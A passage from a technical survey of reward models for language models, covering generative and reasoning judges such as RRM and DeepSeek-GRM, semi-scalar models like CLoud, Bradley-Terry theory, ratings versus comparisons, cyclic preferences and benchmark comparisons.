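$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th check. The paper calls this majority voting, although the method averages probabilities rather than counting verdicts. It uses 32 checks by default. In one example, the check printed in the paper finds an algebra mistake in a solution, but the averaged score is 0.438, so many of the other checks must have missed it.

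A generative verifier can be used in reinforcement learning without written checks. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes verifiers that are given a reference answer and learn without written rationales. The reward is the verifier's confidence in its judgement.

### Reward Reasoning Model: reasoning, then a choice

When judgements are long, most of the signal in next-token training goes into reproducing the wording of the check. If a check has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes only one of the 201 terms in the loss. Next-token training also requires a supply of good checks.

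*Reward Reasoning Model* (RRM) avoids both problems by training with reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. RRM starts from Qwen language models that had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of reasoning. The input is a prompt and exactly two responses, a limit the developers chose to leave more room for reasoning. The instructions list criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and they warn against favouring a response for its position or length. RRM writes out its reasoning, which can vary in length, then puts "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2" in a box that a program can find, with no option to declare a tie.

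During training, RRM receives a reward of +1 if its boxed verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm is GRPO, with the reward model as the policy, so each group consists of several judgements of the same pair.

Suppose RRM writes four judgements about answers A and B, and three of them correctly choose A. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, which average 0.5, so the correct judgements are 0.5 above average and the incorrect one is 1.5 below. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, then makes the tokens of the correct judgements more likely and those of the incorrect judgement less likely. If all four had chosen A, every difference would be zero and RRM would learn nothing from the pair, so computation spent on pairs that are too easy is wasted.

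About 180,000 of the roughly 420,000 training pairs are the ones described earlier, from questions with checkable answers. The rest are three sets of 80,000. One is from Skywork-Reward and another is from Tülu 3, a public training collection. For the third, the developers took prompts from Tülu 3, generated two responses to each with a small model, and had GPT-4o label the better one.

For the 32-billion-parameter RRM, the developers drew from Skywork-Reward five times as often as from each of the other datasets, so it supplied about 62% of the training examples though it holds only 19% of the pairs. The mixture the paper gives for the 7-billion-parameter model omits the pairs with checkable answers.

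RRM isn't shown examples of how to reason, but its reasoning changes during training, at least on the surface. Its developers searched its judgements for words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They found such words in 63% of the trained 32B model's judgements, compared with 53% for the model it started from. Counting words doesn't measure the quality of the checking.

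The reward can't show whether a judgement's reasoning is sound. If A is labelled the better response, a judgement that picks A because it's shorter gets the same +1 as one that picks A after multiplying 7 by 13, and a random guess gets +1 half the time. Over many pairs, sound reasoning should get +1 more often than guessing, so training should favour it, but only if the labels don't also favour some shortcut.

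One way to find out is to grade the critiques themselves. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares judges trained by several methods, including plain fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all of which write a critique and then choose A or B. GPT-5.5 turns the human annotators' feedback on each pair into a checklist of points, then matches the claims in the critique to the points on the list. If the critique makes $a$ claims, the checklist has $h$ points and the matches add up to $M$, the score is

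$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

A critique with six claims, three of which fully match points on a four-point checklist, would score 0.6. Adding vague claims lowers the score, so a judge can't do well just by mentioning everything. The measure depends on another language model to write the checklist and match the claims to it.

### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, a critique and a score for each answer

DeepSeek-GRM first writes *principles*, the criteria for judging answers to this prompt. For the question about 91, these might be a correct conclusion, valid reasoning and clarity. The model then critiques the answers based on the principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10. It generates all of this as a single piece of text, and a program extracts the scores.

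If responses A and B are both in the input, the model still gives each a score, perhaps 9 and 2, rather than choosing between them. Both scores are then based on the same principles.

The idea of writing principles came from a small experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o did no better at judging difficult chat responses when it wrote its own principles first (75.9% accuracy) than when it used none (76.1%). When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, which they later used as a base for DeepSeek-GRM, accuracy rose from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. Filtering required knowing the right answers, so the experiment shows only that good principles help, and the model still had to learn to write them.

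Training has two stages. The first, *rejective fine-tuning*, teaches the format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each training example three times. The developers discard every judgement whose scores disagree with the label, and drop the example if all three judgements are correct, because it's too easy. They then fine-tune the reward model on the remaining judgements with the next-token loss. The data for this stage included about 186,000 judgements and more than a million general instruction examples.

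When an example was too hard for the existing model to judge correctly, the developers could reveal the best answer in the prompt and have the model write a judgement that reached that verdict. This resembles the reference solutions used for GenRM, but it reveals the verdict instead of a worked solution. Judgements written with the verdict revealed sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, because a model that is given the verdict that A is better can praise A without multiplying 7 by 13 to check it.

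The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgements in each group. The reward rule described earlier requires the answer labelled best to outscore every other, so a tie counts as a mistake. Examples with a single answer use questions with checkable solutions. The label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and the score has to match it exactly.

This reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the scores. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same +1 as scores of 7 and 6, so any information about how much better A is has to come from the fine-tuning data or the original language model. The developers also needed a strong penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because with a weaker one the model developed biases and tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt.

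### Voting, and a numeric model that filters the votes

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers several times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. For answer $i$ and $k$ samples, the final reward is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose four samples give these scores:

| Sample | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | A |
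| 4 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Sum | 32 | 28 | A |

Running the judge once would give a tie half the time. Summing the scores from several runs separates the answers and gives a finer scale, since four scores from 1 to 10 can add up to anything from 4 to 40. Shuffling the answers before each run keeps one answer from always benefiting from its position.

The principles change between samples, so a 7 in one sample may not mean the same as a 7 in another. This does little harm if answers A and B are both in the input, because strict principles lower both scores. It could matter more if the model judged A and B in separate runs and one run got stricter principles.

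RRM's outputs are choices, so its developers use a majority vote instead. The result is A whether four of five samples pick A or all five do. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that such votes can miss small differences between answers because each verdict doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, and that they can be biased because ties aren't allowed. Token probabilities recover some of this information. When the researchers weighted a pairwise judge's votes by the probability of the verdict, taking eight samples improved its average benchmark score by 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for unweighted votes.

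Sums have a different weakness. One bad sample can outweigh several good ones. If A gets 8, 8, 8 and 2 while B gets 7 every time, A wins three of the four samples but loses the total by 26 to 28. The 2 might come from a critique that miscalculates 7 × 13 as 81.

To remove such samples, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a *meta reward model*, which gives each set of principles and critiques a number for how likely the resulting scores are to be correct. Only the highest-rated samples, by default the top half, count towards the sum. In the example, if the meta model ranks the faulty critique last, two of the other three samples remain and A wins by 16 to 14.

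The meta model is itself a numeric, absolute reward model. The developers trained it from Gemma-2-27B on right-or-wrong labels, assigned by the same rule that decides whether DeepSeek-GRM earns +1. It adds one forward pass per sample, which takes little compute compared with writing the critique.

The meta model may also account for much of the system's accuracy. With 32 samples, using only the judgement it rated highest gave an average benchmark score of 71.5, slightly better than the 71.0 from adding up all 32. Adding up the 16 it rated highest gave 72.8. At its strongest, DeepSeek-GRM therefore combines a generative model that proposes judgements with a numeric model that selects among them.

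A judge can also make the selection in text. *ReflectRM* (2026) gives the judge a prompt with two answers and two critiques of them, and the judge reasons about which critique is more accurate, fair and insightful. This second judgement is generative and relative, whereas DeepSeek's is numeric and absolute. It also takes more compute, because the judge writes another analysis for every comparison of critiques.

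### Semi-scalar models: a critique, then a numeric head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud, the semi-scalar model mentioned earlier, which keeps the language model's original output layer and adds a numeric head next to it. After CLoud writes its critique, the head computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique, so the program never has to find a score in the text. For answer A, CLoud might write that 7 × 13 is indeed 91, and the head might then output 1.8.

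CLoud learns in three steps. First, the developers fine-tune a language model on critiques written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Next, they have the fine-tuned model write its own critiques of all the training responses and replace the originals with these. Finally, they add the numeric head and train the whole model with two losses at once:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, \hat{c}^+) - r(x, y^-, \hat{c}^-)\big) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critiques}}$$

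The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\hat{c}^+$ and $\hat{c}^-$ are the model's own critiques of them. The second part is the next-token loss on those critiques, which keeps the model able to write them. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two.

CLoud replaces the larger model's critiques with its own, although the larger model's are presumably better, because its numeric head will have to work with CLoud's critiques, mistakes included, after training. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the replacement, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.6 points for the 8B model and 3.0 points for the 70B model.

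*MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, does not follow this advice. It also uses a critique head and a scoring head, but it trains the scoring head on prepared critiques. In use, the head has to score from critiques the model generates, which is the same mismatch that hurt CLoud. The prepared critiques come from human annotators' notes, which *MM-RLHF* reports were too brief to help much until the developers expanded them.

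CLoud can also write several critiques of the same response and average the scores. Ankner and colleagues tried up to 16 critiques and found that accuracy improved only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.7 points for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 70B model. On those tasks, only responses of one or two sentences benefited consistently. For longer responses, the 8B model's accuracy fell when it averaged more than eight critiques.

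Liu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the version of CLoud they built. Taking eight samples instead of one improved its average benchmark score by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attribute the small gain to the lack of variation in the scores CLoud assigns.

The models' designs may explain why, though neither paper tests this. DeepSeek-GRM samples its score as a token, so randomness can affect the score directly as well as through the critique. CLoud's head adds no randomness and reads the same prompt and response each time, so only the critique varies. The Bradley-Terry loss also rewards the head for ranking A above B whatever the critiques contain, so the head may learn to rely on the response and give less weight to the critique's wording. If four critiques of answer A led to scores of 1.82, 1.79, 1.84 and 1.80, and the scores for B stayed near −0.6, averaging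 would not change the ranking.

Stable scores aren't a fault in themselves, but if CLoud ranks two answers wrongly, more critiques are unlikely to correct the ranking. GenRM-CoT, which Liu, Wang and colleagues also count as semi-scalar, seems to behave differently, at least in mathematics. Its score is the probability of a verdict that follows a written check, and a check that finds an error can move that probability from near 1 to near 0. The solution with the algebra mistake scored 0.438 because its checks disagreed, and averaging can change the result in such cases.

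## What theory says about scoring singly and comparing

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, because a constant $c(x)$ added to every score for prompt $x$ cancels out of the loss:

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c(x)) - (r_B + c(x))\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The constant can be different for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the two answers about 91 scores of 1.8 and −0.6, and gives two poems written for another prompt 5.1 and 4.0. A second model that gave the answers about 91 scores of 11.8 and 9.4 and kept the poems' scores the same would have the same loss. The first model scores both poems above the correct answer about 91, while the second scores even the wrong answer above both poems. We can't tell from preference data which model is right if every comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

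### When the constant matters

For many uses the constant is harmless. Best-of-N chooses among answers to one prompt, so a shift moves all the candidates together. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and the constant disappears with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, proved a similar result for the usual reinforcement-learning objective, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

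$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

A constant multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the factor cancels. (This concerns only the policy that training aims for. Developers often shift the scores to average zero anyway, because it makes them less variable.)

The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep every response above a threshold. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this kind of selection on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four human-rated responses each. They pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Across six open reward models, the kept responses had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for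 a random selection.

They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, so a benchmark of response pairs would show no difference. But the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A Skywork model trained only on pairs had the largest drop, which removed most of its advantage over random selection.

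So the constants carried useful information even though the loss doesn't determine them. One likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about good answers also affects the overall level of its scores. The loss doesn't guarantee that the constants will be useful, so a developer who wants to filter data across prompts has to test whether they are.

Comparisons between answers to *different* prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for collecting them because they would make labels more accurate. Two random answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only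 on the size of that difference. This is doubtful for a choice between a poem and a mathematical proof, which may be hard to compare even when one is much better of its kind.

### When only the order matters

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to be *order consistent*, meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Any increasing function of the true reward would do, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three responses would work as well as 1, 10 and 100.

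The Bradley-Terry model aims for more than this, because it also tries to get the probability of each preference right. It requires stronger assumptions in return. Each response must have a fixed true value, annotators must differ from it by some personal error, and the difference between two such errors must follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues don't reject the model. They prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently regular true reward, a neural network trained this way recovers the true differences between scores. The proof relies on the network generalising from similar responses, since a typical dataset compares each response only once. (Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole language models by the same method, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.)

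If only the order of responses matters, a developer can use a simpler method: split the pairs, label every preferred response "win" and every rejected one "loss", and train an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier's score for a response, before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared such classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs and present the classifiers as a more flexible alternative. But the classifier doesn't solve the problem of comparing prompts. Each pair gives its prompt one win and one loss, so easy and hard prompts both have an average win rate of half.

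Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the differences between them, because the formula for the best policy uses the exponential of the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two good responses, one that beats a reference response 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and $\beta = 1$, training makes the policy favour the slightly better response by an extra factor of 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the factor is only 1.01, even though both rewards rank the two responses the same way.

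They recommend the second reward because a learned model probably can't tell such responses apart reliably. To compute it, the developer first subtracts the reference response's score, which cancels the prompt's constant. Without that step, the result of a nonlinear transformation such as the logarithm would depend on a constant that the data don't determine.

### Regressing ratings or rating differences

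When annotators have rated each response, a developer can train on the ratings or on the differences between them. Several research groups have converted ratings into pairs, with mixed results. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the conversion should help.

Their dataset has $N_x$ prompts, each with the same number of rated responses, and $N$ rated responses in total. *Value regression* is the ordinary regression on ratings described earlier. *Value difference regression* takes two responses to the same prompt and minimises the squared error between the difference in scores and the difference in ratings. Both methods produce a model that scores one response at a time, so the analysis concerns only the training loss. Its results don't transfer to a judge such as RRM that reads two responses together.

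The central assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b^*(x)$$

The model can learn $f^*$, but it may be unable to represent the other part, $b^*$, which is a disturbance that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose an easy prompt has responses rated 8 and 7, and a hard prompt has responses rated 4 and 3. For both prompts, the better response checks its result and the other doesn't. Both rating differences are 1, so difference regression gets two examples in which checking goes with a rating one point higher. Rating regression must also fit the four-point gap between the prompts, which is unrelated to checking.

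This can lead rating regression to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model can detect only whether a response includes a check, and the dataset has four responses to each prompt:

| | Ratings with a check | Ratings without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 8 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Hard prompt | 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |

Rating regression would learn a score of 5 for responses with a check and 6 for responses without one, so it would rank the worse response higher for both prompts. Difference regression would learn that a check adds one point. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the rating model, but a larger model that could recognise hard prompts might.

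Lee and colleagues first consider a finite class, in which training chooses from a fixed, finite list of possible scorers. They measure the error in the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Leaving out numerical constants and a factor that grows slowly with the length of the list, their upper bounds on this error are:

$$\text{ratings: } \; 2\varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\quad \text{differences: } \; \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}$$

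Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the ratings, $R$ is the largest possible rating, and $F$ is the largest score that any scorer on the list can give. The *misspecification error* $\varepsilon$ is the squared error that remains for the best scorer on the list. It doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, but differencing removes it. Differencing also divides the $FR$ term by the number of responses instead of the number of prompts, so extra responses to the same prompts reduce that term. These are only upper bounds, but the paper also constructs a case in which rating regression fails and difference regression almost always finds the best response once there are enough prompts.

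For linear classes, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features (as with a scalar head on a frozen language model), neither method is always better. Differencing still removes the disturbance, but it can also discard useful data. For example, if every response to some prompts includes a check and no response to the others does, comparing responses to the same prompt can't reveal what a check is worth. Rating regression can still learn this by comparing responses across prompts, provided that the prompts don't differ for other reasons. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with no disturbance, rating regression did better in every run where informative pairs from a single prompt were possible. When they kept those pairs rare and increased the disturbance, difference regression did better.

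They also trained linear scorers on the hidden states of a small Llama model, using 800 prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, difference regression chose clearly better responses for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the average loss from not choosing the best response by 10% to 24%. Human preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on them.

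The *Poolwise* experiments provide a test with human ratings, because they compare rating regression and difference regression, among other training losses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each. On HelpSteer, with four responses per prompt, difference regression ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly and rating regression 75.3%. On pairs from HelpSteer2, rating regression did better, with 68.1% against 65.0%. This fits the theory, because differencing removes the variation due to the prompt, which is about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings and almost none of it in HelpSteer2's. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of responses per prompt.

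Rating regression did better at selecting across prompts on both datasets, by 0.12 and 0.06 rating points. This task requires the part of the rating that differencing discards, which is a disturbance only when the goal is to choose between answers to the same prompt.

### Noisy ratings and the information that comparisons lose

All of this assumes the ratings have already been collected. A developer who hasn't collected labels yet also has to decide whether to ask people for ratings or comparisons. Ratings seem safer, because they can turn two ratings into a comparison but can't recover ratings from a comparison.

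Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that this reasoning fails for human judgements. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. Each worker received, at random, either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Five of the tasks had known answers:

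| Task | Wrong, asked to compare | Wrong, asked for numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

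People evidently don't compare two items by first putting a number on each, because then the two error rates should be about the same. The remaining tasks, on advertising taglines and image search results, are closer to judging chatbot answers. They had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparisons again did better, but only slightly, with a disagreement rate of 29% against 31% for scores on the taglines and 22% against 27% on the search results.

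Each comparison still carries less information than a number does. To weigh this against the lower noise, Shah and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any method of estimation can guarantee when the true values are as unfavourable as possible. For $d$ items and $n$ judgements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{rating}}^2}{n} \;\text{ for ratings, and }\; C\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{comparison}}^2}{n} \;\text{ for comparisons}$$

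The theorem gives only a range for $C$, which also depends on how far apart the items are. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so collecting more labels doesn't change which method is better. Comparing gives the smaller error if its noise is low enough.

The range for $C$ is too wide to show which method is better in most real cases. By the paper's formulas, comparisons are certain to be better only if their noise variance is at least 80 times smaller than that of ratings, and ratings are certain to be better only if their noise variance is at least 5,000 times smaller than that of comparisons. The practical advice is to collect a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measure the noise. When the researchers estimated the true values from five workers' answers, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33 for ratings)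 and made no real difference for spelling (0.36 against 0.35).

However carefully people compare two answers, the comparison doesn't record how strongly they prefer one. Suppose 60% of users value answer A two points above B, 40% value it four points below, and each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A would win about 54% of the comparisons, although B is worth 0.4 points more on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows more generally that, even with one prompt and two responses, choice probabilities alone can't reliably identify the response with the greater total value unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage over the other.

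*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm given only comparisons can always find the language model that is most preferred across prompts. For example, if one model wins on a question about medication and another wins on two requests for a joke, the comparisons don't show that the medical question matters more.

### Preferences that go in circles

So far, every response has had a true value, and the problem was to estimate it. Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Here "beats" means winning more than half of the comparisons. No single score per response can represent this:

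1. A beats B and B beats C, so $r_A > r_B$ and $r_B > r_C$.
2. Therefore $r_A > r_C$.
3. But C beats A, so $r_C > r_A$, which is a contradiction.

The proof applies to every reward model that gives each response a single fixed number, regardless of the model's size, the amount of data, or whether a head or a written judgement produced the score.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes would minimise its loss by giving all three poems the same score, so it would predict 50% for every pair.

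A judge that reads two responses can represent the cycle, because it can give any verdict on any pair. But to learn all the preferences among $K$ responses, a developer has to run it on every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a *general preference model* that needs only one pass per response. It turns each response into a short list of numbers, $v$, and a fixed formula compares two lists. With two numbers per response, the formula is

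$$s(A \succ B) = v_{A,1}\,v_{B,2} - v_{A,2}\,v_{B,1}$$

The probability that A wins is $\sigma(s)$. Swapping A and B always reverses the sign.

The two numbers are coordinates, so each response is a point on a plane. For points at the same distance from the centre, A beats B if the shorter way round the circle from A to B is anticlockwise. Suppose A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1. The shorter way from each point to the next is 120 degrees anticlockwise, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each win has $s \approx 0.87$ and a probability of about 70%.

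If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $v_{A,1} - v_{B,1}$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry difference. Longer lists combine several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of $2K$ numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among $K$ responses. In their tests on cyclic data, their model was almost always right, while the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the underlying formula comes from older work in utility theory that was intended to allow such cycles.

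In practice, a developer fixes the length of the lists in advance, which limits what the model can represent. Suppose a fourth poem, D, beats all three poems in the cycle. With two numbers per response, A, B and C would all have to lie in the half of the plane anticlockwise from D. They can't, because points that form a cycle surround the centre. Adding a second plane solves this case. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that for any fixed list length, the model can't represent some combination of a cycle and a dominant response.

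Preference data can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits a set of preferences into a part that follows from single scores and a cyclic remainder. Suppose the scores favour A over B by 2, B over C by 2 and A over C by 4. A cyclic part of size 1 changes these differences to 3, 3 and 3. The order is still A, B, C, but no set of scores gives exactly these differences, because A would have to lead C by 6. A scalar model would choose the right winner but misjudge the strength of the preferences. A cyclic part of size 5 would make C beat A and so create a cycle.

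How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. Researchers have measured the frequency of cycles in judges by testing them on sets of three or more responses. A general preference model also does not specify which response best-of-N should choose from a cycle, or what reward each response should get in reinforcement learning.

### Order, reasoning and a changing policy

The general preference model's formula gives the same verdict whichever response comes first, and so does subtracting one absolute score from another. A language model that reads two responses in sequence may change its verdict when their order is swapped. Zhang and colleagues report that such judges' verdicts still depend heavily on order even when developers shuffle the responses during training. The theorems about comparisons don't account for this error.

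These results also don't account for reasoning. Shah and colleagues treat the noise in a judgement as fixed, but a generative model that writes out its reasoning may reduce that noise in both ratings and comparisons. The results don't predict how large the reduction would be, or whether ratings or comparisons would benefit more.

Lee and colleagues' guarantees also assume that all the training responses come from one fixed policy and that this policy covers the responses the scorer will later choose among. Best-of-N with the same policy nearly meets these conditions. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so over time the policy's responses become unlike those in the training data. The penalty in the usual objective slows this change, and Rafailov and colleagues say that one of its purposes is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

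## Benchmark experiments at equal training data and at equal compute

The quickest way to compare reward models is to test them on answers that already have labels. A benchmark supplies prompts, two or more answers to each, and a label for the best answer. A reward model's score is usually the percentage of prompts for which it picks that answer. These tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy, but training experiments are needed to find out whether a high score leads to a better policy. A gap between the scores of a generative and a discriminative model helps compare the two types only if both models started from similar language models and learned from similar data. Few published comparisons meet that condition.

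### What the benchmarks measure

The response pairs in RewardBench fall into four categories: chat, "chat hard", safety and reasoning. The worse response often has a subtle flaw that a careful reader can verify. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RewardBench may now be too easy. RewardBench 2 has four responses per prompt, so a random choice is right only about a quarter of the time.

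Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a set of tests that take little compute and whose scores are meant to correlate with the quality of policies after reinforcement learning. It has two parts: PPE Preference, which uses human preferences, and PPE Correctness, which uses questions with checkable answers in subjects including mathematics, science and general knowledge. PPE Correctness supplies 32 answers per question, so it can also test best-of-N selection.

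RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Omni-Reward*). Its labels came from GPT-4's ratings, so a high RMB score means agreement with GPT-4, whereas PPE Preference measures agreement with people and PPE Correctness measures agreement with an answer key.

### One base model for every family

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They built every kind of reward model on Gemma-2-27B and trained each on all the DeepSeek-GRM training data compatible with its format.

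| Reward model | Family | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | Generative, relative | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM (Bradley-Terry) | Numeric, absolute | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | Semi-scalar, absolute | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | Numeric, relative | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
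| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative, absolute | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | Generative, absolute | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and meta model | Generative, absolute | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

(The four scores for 32 votes actually average 70.8. The paper gives 71.0.)

The paper lists LLM-as-a-Judge among the baselines that the researchers re-implemented with compatible data, so they probably trained this judge instead of only prompting it.

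The two numeric models average 68.8 and the two generative models average 68.9 without voting, so a written judgement brings no general advantage here. DeepSeek-GRM leads the numeric models by 0.9 points or more, but that lead depends on its training recipe. Without the step in which it writes its own principles, its average fell to 67.5, below every other model in the table.

Scores differ far more on individual benchmarks than on average. The order reverses on PPE Correctness, where the Bradley-Terry model scores 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM scores 59.8. Even with 32 votes and the meta model, DeepSeek-GRM reaches only 63.2. This is surprising because writing out a check should help most on questions with checkable answers. The Bradley-Terry model also scores 3.6 points higher on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with people.

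DeepSeek-GRM's lead in the average comes largely from RMB, where it beats the Bradley-Terry model by 11.1 points. Without RMB, the averages would be 72.6 for PairRM, 72.2 for Bradley-Terry, 70.5 for CLoud and 70.2 for DeepSeek-GRM. Only the full system with the meta model, at 73.6, would still beat the numeric models. Generative judges may have an advantage on RMB because its labels came from GPT-4, which is also a generative judge. GPT-4o's RMB score of 73.8 is the highest of any model that Liu, Wang and colleagues list, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

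The families are probably good at different things, since DeepSeek-GRM trails by about seven points on one benchmark and leads by eleven on another. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead describe the numeric and semi-scalar models as biased towards particular kinds of task and DeepSeek-GRM as much less so, but the same figures would also support calling DeepSeek-GRM the uneven one.

The gain from voting is also smaller against a stronger baseline. The 2.7-point improvement from eight samples is measured against one randomly sampled judgement, which scores 67.9. A single judgement scores 69.9 if the model always picks its most likely next token, and voting improves on that by only 0.7 points with eight samples and 1.1 with 32. Part of the gain from voting therefore makes up for the loss from random sampling.

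### Reasoning with the training data held fixed

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests how reasoning before a verdict affects a generative judge. It compares RRM, which reasons first, with DirectJudge, which sees the same two answers but states its verdict immediately. The researchers trained both from the same base models and on the same pairs. The table gives their RewardBench scores.

| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
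|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

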